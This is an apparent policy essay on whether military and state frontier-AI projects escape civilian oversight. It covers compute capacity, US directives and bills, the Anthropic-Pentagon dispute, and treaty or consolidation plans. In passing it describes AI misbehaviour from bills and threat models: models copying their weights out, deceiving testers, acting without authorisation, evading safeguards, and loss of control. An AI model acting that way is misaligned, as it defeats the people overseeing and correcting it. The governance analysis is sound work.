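At least one government has enough computing power to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, can perform about 10^15 low-precision operations a second, and big training runs get perhaps a third of that in practice. A 10^26 run therefore needs around 35,000 H100s for 100 days. The NNSA owns El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that simulates nuclear weapons. It has about 44,000 chips of roughly the same speed for this kind of arithmetic, so on paper it could finish the run in about 80 days. There is no sign that anyone has tried. The laboratory would have to interrupt the machine's weapons simulations for that time,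 and it would need training software and data that companies have spent years refining.

Governments would find it harder to match the best models, because companies own most AI computing power. The fullest public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that companies' share of global AI computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The gap keeps growing, because companies' total capacity has increased 2.7-fold a year and the public sector's 1.8-fold, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

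The largest AI supercomputer in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips and used as much electricity as 250,000 households. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues calculated that its hardware cost $7 billion. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that pace has held, today's largest site has the computing power of about 1.6 million of those chips and could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the legal threshold, in about two days. A government that took three months to reach that threshold would have a model far behind what companies sell.

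These published totals don't separate out computers that belong to armies or intelligence agencies, and Epoch's public-sector category includes universities and civilian laboratories. Epoch also warns that its ownership data misses some chips.

Budgets follow a similar pattern for now. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Clawdbytes (2026), a digest of Epoch's newsletter. That is ten times the launch figure for Genesis. The four 2025 Pentagon contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million over two years.

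But the US government could find the money if it wanted to. The hardware for Colossus cost less than 1% of the Pentagon's annual budget, which is close to a trillion dollars. (Epoch AI estimates that worldwide AI investment is also approaching a trillion dollars a year.) Congress would have to approve the purchase, and the government would have to wait its turn for chips. This would take a year or two but wouldn't stop a determined president.

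Skilled people may be harder for governments to get than chips. About 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff from the Energy Department, together with private-sector specialists, contribute to Genesis, according to ExecutiveGov. But physicists who simulate materials don't necessarily know how to pre-train a language model, and nobody has published a count of government staff who have done it at scale. NSPM-11 orders agencies to use special pay and hiring powers for AI specialists and to set up a reserve of outside experts they can call on, which suggests the government doesn't have enough specialists of its own.

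A government short of staff and chips can also start from weights that somebody else has trained. In hacking tests, the best openly downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. An army could train such a model further, as in the Heron example, and skip the most expensive stage of training.

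Outside the United States, the public evidence is much thinner. Britain's defence ministry buys AI and cloud services from American firms such as Palantir and Google. The country's best-known public AI computer, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 chips and would need nearly two years for a training run of 10^26 operations. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement with Mistral, which has probably never trained a model with that much compute. Israel's signals intelligence corps, Unit 8200, reportedly trained a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. This is the nearest thing to a public example of an intelligence service making its own general model, though nothing suggests it was close to the frontier. Researchers at Chinese military institutes adapted Meta's open Llama model into a military chatbot in 2024.

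Of these four, only China has the computing power to matter soon. It had about 15% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025, compared with 75% for the United States, according to Epoch data quoted by Human Progress. Elsewhere, governments are mostly buying infrastructure. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database of state-backed projects from the American think tank CNAS, shows that 59% involve datacentres, chips or access to computing, and 32% involve building or adapting models.

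### Which activities could be critical attempts?

A model that the public already uses has not caused a global catastrophe so far. If an agency runs the same model, most of any irreversible risk arose earlier, when the company first trained and used it. The agency could still add some risk by connecting the model to military networks or hacking tools that no civilian customer has. It could also adopt a model very early, while the developer is still learning what the model can do, as the NSA reportedly did with Mythos.

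Light fine-tuning also mostly reuses an existing model. Training Claude to refuse fewer requests involving classified documents doesn't give it the ability to overpower anyone. Heavy further training is different, because developers now get much of a model's skill at coding and long tasks from the training that follows pre-training. If an agency used as much compute to teach a model to break into networks as the developer had used to pre-train it, the result would be effectively a new model, with abilities that no civilian had tested. Where to draw the line between light and heavy training is a matter of judgment. The European Commission's test sets it at a third of the original compute, but a dangerous change might need less.

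A contractor's separate model belongs with whichever kind of training produced it. On the public evidence, Claude Gov belongs with light fine-tuning.

A state that pre-trained a model more advanced than any company's would plainly be making a new attempt, possibly a critical one. No government appears able to do this alone now. The US could probably do it only after a year or two of buying and hiring, or by taking over a company's staff and datacentres. Some proposals for a state-run AI project involve such a takeover.

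Using AI to improve AI doesn't fit neatly with any of these activities. An agency could use a company's model to help develop that model's successors inside a secure datacentre, without buying more chips. If the NNSA's "self-improving" models ever worked this way, they could become a critical attempt even though the agency started by reusing someone else's model. I would put more weight on this route than on a secret copy of a company's pre-training run, because it needs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

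### What secrecy hides

The released records often leave out the most important details. The Pentagon expanded the four 2025 contracts over time, but the versions released to The Intercept have the new deliverables blacked out for military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The government also redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The papers released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' classified-network contracts.

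Military AI work is harder to track because the Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal procurement rules and so don't appear in the public spending database, as Poulson explains in an article on OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command. 404 Media found that the Air Force paid more than $100,000 to a firm that provides generative AI to the government, and answered a request for the test records with whole pages redacted. Congress doesn't seem to get much more information. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the limits in its contracts.

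Outsiders can't tell whether companies have begun training on classified data, how large the secret clusters are, or how agencies have modified the models they hold. The published contracts also don't show whether any agency uses AI to do AI research.

There are no reports of a secret government site on the scale of Colossus, which is decent evidence that no state is secretly pre-training at the frontier. Such a site draws 300 megawatts, takes a visible construction project and needs a chip supplier, so a government probably couldn't keep it secret for long. The lack of reports is weak evidence about fine-tuning, because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle already host classified networks, and a few thousand chips working on a secret model in one of their buildings would look the same from outside as a few thousand chips answering customers' questions.

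## Who checks military AI if civilian regulators do not?

Supporters of national-security exemptions can fairly point out that military AI exempt from civilian rules is still subject to others. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, presidents instruct the security agencies on AI, Congress passes a defence act every year, and inspectors general and judges can examine what went wrong.

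Most of these checks apply to a weapon or a use. A critical attempt could begin earlier, while engineers are still training a model and before anyone has used it. The United States is the best place to test the argument, because it has the most computing power and publishes a lot about its checks.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The current version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the development and use of weapons with autonomous functions. An autonomous weapon is roughly one that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Under the directive, commanders and operators must still be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

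The directive relies mainly on reviews by senior officials. They review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies, according to the Pentagon's account reprinted in Army Recognition's *US DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. One exemption covers systems that defend a base or a ship from incoming attacks while a person supervises. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The reviewers can reject a weapon, but the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, told reporters, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

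The directive's review before development would not cover a dangerous training run, because the directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. It also excludes cyber capabilities, even autonomous ones. Suppose the army's engineers let Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, choose a drone's targets. Reviewers would have to approve the drone, but they would have had no say in the training run that produced Heron. If the army used Heron only to break into enemy networks, the reviewers would not examine it at all.

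Section 3(a) of NSPM-11, Trump's June 2026 memorandum, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July, and no new text appears to have been published as of early December. Congress may know more, since a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

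The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thinks the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the definition should cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that delivers the explosive. This would be a large and sensible extension, but it would still exclude a general model in training because it starts from software that selects targets.

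### What NSPM-11 requires of the agencies

Section 2(c) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the AI that agencies adopt to be steerable as well as controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to what researchers mean by alignment, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee it for a frontier model. However, the requirement applies to AI that agencies *adopt*, and an agency could argue that it hasn't adopted a model it is still training.

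The testing duties are more concrete. Section 5(f) required the NSA, acting for the Pentagon, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October. Section 5(e) set the same deadline for a joint strategy on managing AI risk, with baseline security practices for every agency in the field. White House officials review both documents before publication, and the testing methods need only be published "where appropriate".

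Good test methods could help during development, since engineers can test a half-trained model as easily as a finished one. But the memorandum doesn't specify what an agency must do if a model fails, or what test result would require pausing a training run. Section 5(d) also directs agencies to prioritise research on reliability and control, which is welcome but doesn't require them to halt any development.

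Section 2(d) makes commanders and agency heads accountable for how their people use AI. It also bars the agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. The drafters were therefore willing to restrict development to protect civil liberties, but they wrote nothing comparable about losing control. Even on civil liberties, the Electronic Privacy Information Center objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights while it speeds up deployment.

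### Two bodies in the defence act for fiscal 2026

In December 2025 Congress created two Pentagon bodies through the annual defence authorisation act.

Section 1533 required the Pentagon to set up, by June 2026, a team led by its chief digital and AI officer to assess AI models. The team has until June 2027 to write a common framework covering areas such as performance, security and testing, and until January 2028 to assess the department's major AI systems with it. This should produce the first consistent record of which models the Pentagon has and how well they work. The team mainly assesses systems that the department uses or may buy, so it probably wouldn't review an in-house training run until there was a system to assess.

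Section 1535 creates an AI Futures Steering Committee, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. Its tasks include forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI, studying what rivals are doing, and proposing how the department should adopt such systems and limit their risks. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027 and expires at the end of that year.

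Of these bodies, only this committee covers the kind of AI that could make an attempt critical. It could recommend that no military laboratory start a run above a certain size without an outside review. But it can't approve or stop a project, and its members lead the department that would carry the project out. Because its job includes keeping ahead of China, it may also conclude that going too slowly is the greater risk.

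### Congress, inspectors general and courts

Congressional committees have more power than any other outside body because they control funding. A new frontier AI project costing billions of dollars would need money approved by Congress, even if the details appeared only in a classified annex to the budget.

The defence committees in Congress also have a right to early notice of the most secret work. The Pentagon must notify them and wait 30 days before starting a special access programme, a category with tighter controls than ordinary classification. Unusually, this check comes before anything is built. But officials choose whether to use the category, and for some programmes the secretary can restrict the reports to a few committee leaders. The law also does not require evidence that engineers can control what they are building, so members would have to think to ask about that themselves.

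Inspectors general are auditors inside each department who report to its head and to Congress. A 2020 audit by the Pentagon's inspector general found that military units and contractors building AI didn't consistently protect the data they used. An auditor with clearances and subpoena power could in principle inspect a training run. But the defence secretary can block an audit that touches sensitive operations or intelligence if he decides national security requires it, though Congress must be told. The office also lost some of its independence in January 2025, when Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

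Courts are the last check to act and the least useful. A plaintiff must show an injury, and a training run that hasn't gone wrong doesn't legally injure anyone. Few people could know enough about a classified run to sue over it, and if someone does sue, the government can ask the judge to exclude state secrets. After an irreversible failure, a court would have no remedy to order.

### What the bills of 2026 would add

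Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the most detailed military AI bill, S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in June. It lists "high-consequence" uses, including nuclear targeting, support for lethal strikes, cyber operations that affect outside networks, and autonomous weapons. Before the Pentagon put one of these into operation, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to confirm in writing that the testing, legal review and shutdown procedures were complete. The secretary would have to notify the armed services committees 15 days in advance, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

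These duties begin with "operational deployment", which the bill defines as use in a real mission, excluding testing, training and experiments in a controlled environment. The notice covers the first deployment of a *category* of application, so a second, more powerful system in the same category might not need a new notice.

Section 5, on reporting, comes closer to the danger. Contractors that supply frontier models would have to report a list of incidents to the Pentagon:

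- A model's attempt to copy its own weights out of a secure system, within 72 hours.
- Newly discovered deception, unauthorised autonomous action or automated research towards more powerful AI, within seven days.

The Pentagon would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. The same duty would apply when it discovers an incident itself. The definition of an incident isn't limited to contractors' models, so it arguably covers a model that the Pentagon built. A department lawyer would reply that the section's heading refers only to contractors.

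The bill would also ban autonomous weapons, including their development, with exceptions such as missile defence. Like Directive 3000.09, it concerns weapons and not general models. The narrower AI Guardrails Act, from Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, would put limits on the Pentagon's use of AI for killing without human authorisation, watching Americans and launching nuclear weapons.

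In October Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose their security practices, who has access to model weights and training, and past cases of models evading safeguards or acting without a prompt. They would also have to certify every 90 days that the information was still accurate. The bill uses the same 72-hour and seven-day deadlines as S. 4656. It would give the Pentagon much more information about its suppliers' laboratories, but it would not give anyone information about the Pentagon's own laboratories.

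Such provisions usually become law as part of the annual defence act. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July, most likely for the fiscal 2027 bill, according to the headline of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's text shows what senators want, but it does not yet bind anyone and can change a great deal before the House and Senate agree on a final version.

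### Anthropic's two limits

The companies that build the models might be a better check than any of these institutions. They know the models best, and the armed forces still depend on these companies. In 2026 a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a supplier could hold its military customer to conditions.

The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security customers but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case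 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion.

The government did far more than cancel a contract. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, "even if unrelated to the military", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon nevertheless wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it found replacements.

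Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that there were two designations, each under a different procurement law. The company therefore sued in two courts, winning one case and losing the other.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation in March and ruled for Anthropic in August. She called the government's record "slim" and found that officials had acted to make a public example of the company, not out of genuine fear of sabotage. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises her ruling as allowing the Pentagon to choose another supplier but not to use unrelated powers to punish a company for refusing its terms.

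The federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the second designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI "during an active military conflict", the war with Iran. In September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding that Hegseth had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

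As of early December, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contractors can't use it on Pentagon work, but the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is blocked. The administration has been divided. In September, a senior defence official restated the exclusion after remarks by the commerce secretary had cast doubt on it (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

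### Should a supplier have a veto?

The Pentagon's argument is easier to defend than its conduct. Elected officials and the commanders under them, not software companies, answer for military decisions. Laws and the chain of command already limit how soldiers may use force, so adding a private limit lets unelected executives decide which lawful operations go ahead. A dispute over what a contract means could also leave troops without a tool in the middle of a battle.

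At the May hearing, the judges who later formed the majority added a technical argument. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box". They are right about Claude, but the same is true of every frontier model. If unpredictability is enough to make a model a security risk, the models the Pentagon replaced Claude with are risks too.

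The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". Other critics worry more about the next company that wants to refuse the Pentagon than about Anthropic. The trade group CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling stretches the idea of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure what might count as one. Anthropic warns in its rehearing request, reported in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former armed service secretaries.

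The critics have the better argument about the label, but the Pentagon has the better argument that it is free to buy elsewhere, which matters more for anyone counting on suppliers as a check. About nine weeks after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies for its classified networks, and most of the work had moved by September. Anthropic stood by its refusal and lost the Pentagon as a customer. The public record doesn't show that the refusal prevented any particular use of AI, though it did start a public argument that led some senators to write bills.

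### Who holds the off switch

NSPM-11 then made it harder for the next supplier to try. Section 2(c) restricts changes to military AI systems and orders agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system the military depends on. Companies can make changes with the government's approval, but it isn't clear whether approval would also let them keep the ability to block, disable or degrade a system. If it wouldn't, they are barred from having an off switch at all. According to a summary from Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz links the rule to the Anthropic dispute.

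Section 3(b) requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year but must report the waiver to the White House within 30 days.

There are good reasons for the rule, since a commander needs to know that a system will work tomorrow and an enemy could steal an off switch held by a company. But a developer may be the first to learn that a model is dangerous, because it sees how the same model behaves in its own laboratory and with millions of other users. If it discovered that the model had been deceiving its testers, the quickest protection would be to shut down every copy. Under section 2(c), it would have to persuade the government to shut down the military's copies. The memorandum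 doesn't require companies to warn the government of such a danger or agencies to act on a warning. S. 4656 would require companies to give the warning, which is a good reason to pass its reporting section even if the rest of the bill fails.

Anthropic's two limits were about how the military would use a finished model and would not have restricted how far anyone could train one. A supplier also has no leverage over an agency that trains its own model or starts from weights anyone can download.

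### What reaches a training run

No check now in force requires anyone to show that a military model is under control before training continues. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a contractor's training run, but it probably doesn't cover runs by an agency itself. The reports in S. 4656 would describe a model's alarming behaviour after it appeared, which would help only if the failure could still be corrected.

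Congress's control of funding comes closest to providing a check. It takes effect before a project starts and can stop it, whether the work is done by an agency or a contractor. The armed services committees could make this a real check by refusing funds for any training run above a set size until an outside team with security clearances had examined the plans. The rule would also have to cover computers the government has already paid for, such as El Capitan, the nuclear weapons laboratories' supercomputer, because a large run there might need no new appropriation.

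## Would plans to consolidate frontier AI reach military projects?

Congress could refuse to fund a dangerous military training run, but no law requires it to. Several plans might fill that gap by limiting frontier AI to far fewer projects, to one, or to none for now, but most were written with companies in mind.

Whether a plan would reach the army's Heron as well as the public one depends on whom it binds, what act triggers it, who may inspect, and what happens to violators. A flaw in any one of these is enough to let a military project escape the plan.

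The plans fall into four types: national licensing of companies, a joint international project, a treaty that caps training for states as well as companies, and a single national project run with or by the defence establishment.

### Licensing the companies

Two leading American developers published proposals for federal rules in June 2026. Khan (2026) goes through OpenAI's proposal clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

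OpenAI's plan puts its duties on companies. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, before releasing them publicly. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Developers would have to publish the findings and their response, and could later be held liable for severe harm. Khan finds this workable for most risks but weakest for catastrophic ones, because liability doesn't undo a loss-of-control event.

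That isn't really a licence. Anthropic followed eight days later with something closer to one, a testing regime modelled on aviation in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail. (The FRONTIER Act's suspension power would go further, because it reaches training.)

Neither proposal would do much about a model that an agency trains for itself. OpenAI's plan would cover some work before release, since the top developers would undergo periodic outside assessments of, among other things, their internal deployments and their progress towards AI that improves itself. But this duty also falls on companies. In the testing provisions, the national security agencies' only role is to lend CAISI their staff and their data on hacking and on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

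The help could still be useful for military oversight. According to Khan, the clearances and data-sharing arrangements it requires do not yet exist in usable form. If Congress created them, a civilian agency would have the cleared staff and access to classified computers it needs to examine a military model, but not the authority to do so.

Licensing in one country also gains only limited time. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A licensing system that slowed U.S. companies but not government agencies might give the agencies a reason to train their own models.

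### One laboratory for everyone

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the most complete plan for a joint project. It proposes a single secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on training models above a compute threshold, which it suggests setting at 10^24 operations. Advanced AI development would be illegal everywhere else, a ban that, read literally, covers armies.

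The plan's enforcement is much narrower than its ban. Each member state would order its cloud-computing providers to refuse training runs above the limit, and the members would check one another's enforcement. The plan relies on cloud providers because almost all AI companies work with them and they already track the size of training runs. But the order wouldn't cover a nuclear weapons laboratory that trains models on its own supercomputer. A government could extend the order to the cloud companies that host its classified networks, but it would then be limiting its own security agencies, which the plan doesn't require.

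A country that breaks the rules would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment. These controls would hurt most countries badly, but they would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

The paper's only reference to the military is to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, which it cites as proof that 130,000 people can keep a secret. It explicitly leaves aside the legal rules that a ban would need. *Taking control* (2023), which supports the same idea, would give the consortium "national-security grade standards" such as clearances and an isolated network. Here too, national security practice is a model for guarding the laboratory, and the plan for sharing the laboratory's results doesn't settle whether member states may use them for military purposes.

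"CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a looser label. Hausenloy and colleagues say that MAGIC goes further than other proposals for international AI laboratories because it would restrict all outside development at once. Without such restrictions, a joint laboratory would just be one more project.

CERN is an awkward precedent because its founding convention kept the laboratory civilian but did not limit what member states did at home. Under the 1953 convention, CERN was to have "no concern with work for military requirements". France, a member state, tested its first nuclear weapon in 1960. Forethought's version of a joint AI project is better on this point because its approval rule for large training runs applies to the member countries themselves.

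### A cap that binds states as well as firms

The parties to a treaty are states, but the treaty may require them only to regulate their companies. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also restricts the state's own training. Each party agrees "to not conduct training runs above these thresholds" and not to permit anyone in its jurisdiction to do so. This commitment covers a ministry whether or not it counts as a "person" or a "developer", and the articles on training contain no defence exemption.

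The draft also closes the gap in the EU's Act, whose coverage depends on a system's purpose. It treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a ministry couldn't defend one by citing a military need.

The agreement's limits also cover further training. For models that existed before the agreement, the limit is 10^23 operations, a thousandth of what the army could use on its copy of Heron without becoming a provider under the European Commission's test.

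Smaller runs need permission if they exceed 10^22 operations. Before such a run, the government must hand over the code, the training data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the United States and China must then be on site and approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The inspectors can't take data away. The coalition's technical body can later pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

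Taken literally, this would put a Chinese official in the machine room of an American nuclear weapons laboratory before the laboratory could train even a modest language model. Sixteen H100 chips would reach 10^22 operations in about a week. The authors evidently expected secret work to come up, because they list classified data among the things the access rules must protect. They also concede that the political will for the agreement does not exist.

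They are more accommodating about datacentres that aren't supposed to be training AI. Article VII lets checks vary with a site's national-security sensitivity, so sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreigners. They write in their commentary that "intelligence agencies or militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centers", many of which have nothing to do with AI. Inspectors would still have to confirm that nothing dangerous was happening there. The authors admit that other countries might find the arrangement unfair.

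A more serious problem is that a military laboratory that asks to train a model faces the strictest checks in the draft treaty, while one that declares no AI training may get the lightest. Light checks are a reasonable compromise for a signals agency's ordinary computers, but if a protected channel formed under the treaty, it would probably form among the facilities that declare no AI training.

Cheating would be hard to catch in the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Any party may request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, but the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China are the Council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own facilities. The draft also caps these inspections at 20 a year in any one country and gives the inspected country a say in who the inspectors are.

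Each government would therefore rely heavily on its own intelligence services, which the parties promise not to obstruct. Scher and colleagues think these services could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, but are unsure about one of 1,000. At the chip speed they assume, 1,000 H100s would need only about 12 days to reach the 10^24 limit.

The draft also relies on insiders, because spying may not work inside military facilities. It protects contractors and public officials who report violations. It bars governments from prosecuting them in retaliation and has other countries offer them asylum. Nothing now in force in the US does as much about the secrecy problem. The asylum clause may be more valuable than the bar on prosecution, because a government that had broken a ban on superintelligence would probably also break its promise not to prosecute the person who exposed it.

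If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring or the surrender of chips and call for sanctions. The council acts by consensus, so a permanent member could presumably block a finding against itself. As a last resort, Article XII lets any party act alone against a project, through cyber sabotage, seizure of chips or military strikes, and the other parties agree not to treat a measured action as aggression. That threat is credible against a company in a small country, but carrying it out against the Pentagon or the Chinese army would mean attacking a nuclear power. The draft covers military projects more completely than any other plan here, but the two strongest militaries' compliance would depend mostly on whether they still wanted the agreement.

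Other proposals resemble MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties, though it introduces the danger as the work of "a few artificial intelligence (AI) companies". *A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and others, calls for a 20-year ban on superintelligence. Plans like these should be judged by whether their limits apply to the state's own laboratories in the same words as to everyone else's.

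### When the government runs the last project

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and asked Congress to direct the defence secretary to give AI supplies the top priority rating for industrial orders.

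The recommendation is a request for money, so it binds nobody. An act of Congress would trigger it. There would be no inspector and no violator, because the government would build the system itself. The new project would leave other projects open, and consolidation would happen only if the government then absorbed the companies' staff and datacentres or outlawed their rival work.

Supporters of consolidation have a case, since a state can guard model weights better than a startup can, elected officials would be in charge, and merging several American companies into one project would reduce the number of American attempts to build superintelligence. They also argue that if China is going to build it regardless, the US should build it first.

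But the project would be the kind that civilian rules leave out. If the Pentagon or an intelligence agency ran it, its computers would very likely be national security systems, and its staff would classify most of what they learned. The FRONTIER Act probably wouldn't apply to it, and it is unclear whether the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would. This plan might therefore leave the only remaining project outside the rules, whereas a military exemption under the other plans would leave out just one of the projects.

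Katzke and Futerman (2025) make the best-developed objection to such a race in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this, but argue that these same premises make a race extremely dangerous for the country running it.

One danger is that the project provokes a war. A weapon that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent threatens the rival's survival, so the rival has reason to attack datacentres and chip factories before the project finishes. It has more reason to strike if its spies can't steal the model, since stealing it would let the rival keep up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

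Another risk is loss of control. A decisive advantage requires AI abilities to improve faster than rivals can match, which leaves less time to develop ways of controlling the systems. Katzke and Futerman take no view on how likely loss of control is in general, but argue that it is more likely if their opponents' assumptions are true.

Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup far easier. The authors expect a racing government to build the system quickly and in secret, without public input, which undercuts the argument that the government is defending democracy. A military exemption would add to this danger by removing some of the outsiders who might notice it.

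They accept that a frightened government may still race. Suppose the US sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if the US holds back. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build a superintelligence.

Whether a government does better by holding back depends on how confident it is that its rival will do the same. In the paper's illustration, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If a government believes there is a probability *p* that its rival will hold back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine.

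The numbers are invented, and different ones would change the result. If racing alone were worth 9, for example, each side would need to be more than 50% confident in the other. But the structure explains why exempting armies would damage a consolidation regime. Each government fears the other's *state* project. An agreement to inspect companies but not defence ministries gives neither side much reason to raise its estimate of *p*, so both may keep a military project going as insurance.

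The objection is weaker if superintelligence arrives gradually, because then no single project threatens to disarm its rivals. Gradual arrival also weakens the case for a crash programme. I'm less convinced by the authors' claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and so easy to verify. The Pentagon now runs commercial models on classified networks, partly in commercial datacentres, and the same chips serve military and civilian uses.

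### Where diplomacy stands

Current diplomacy is far from any of these plans. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) says that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight.

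The next day he told the Security Council to use two new UN bodies for this work. One is a scientific panel that gives every country the same evidence about AI, and the other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all countries can discuss it. The General Assembly's first resolution on AI, in March 2024, covered only the "non-military domain", and both bodies appear to have inherited that limit. If so, the panel's evidence on frontier AI would leave out the projects that governments are most likely to hide from one another.

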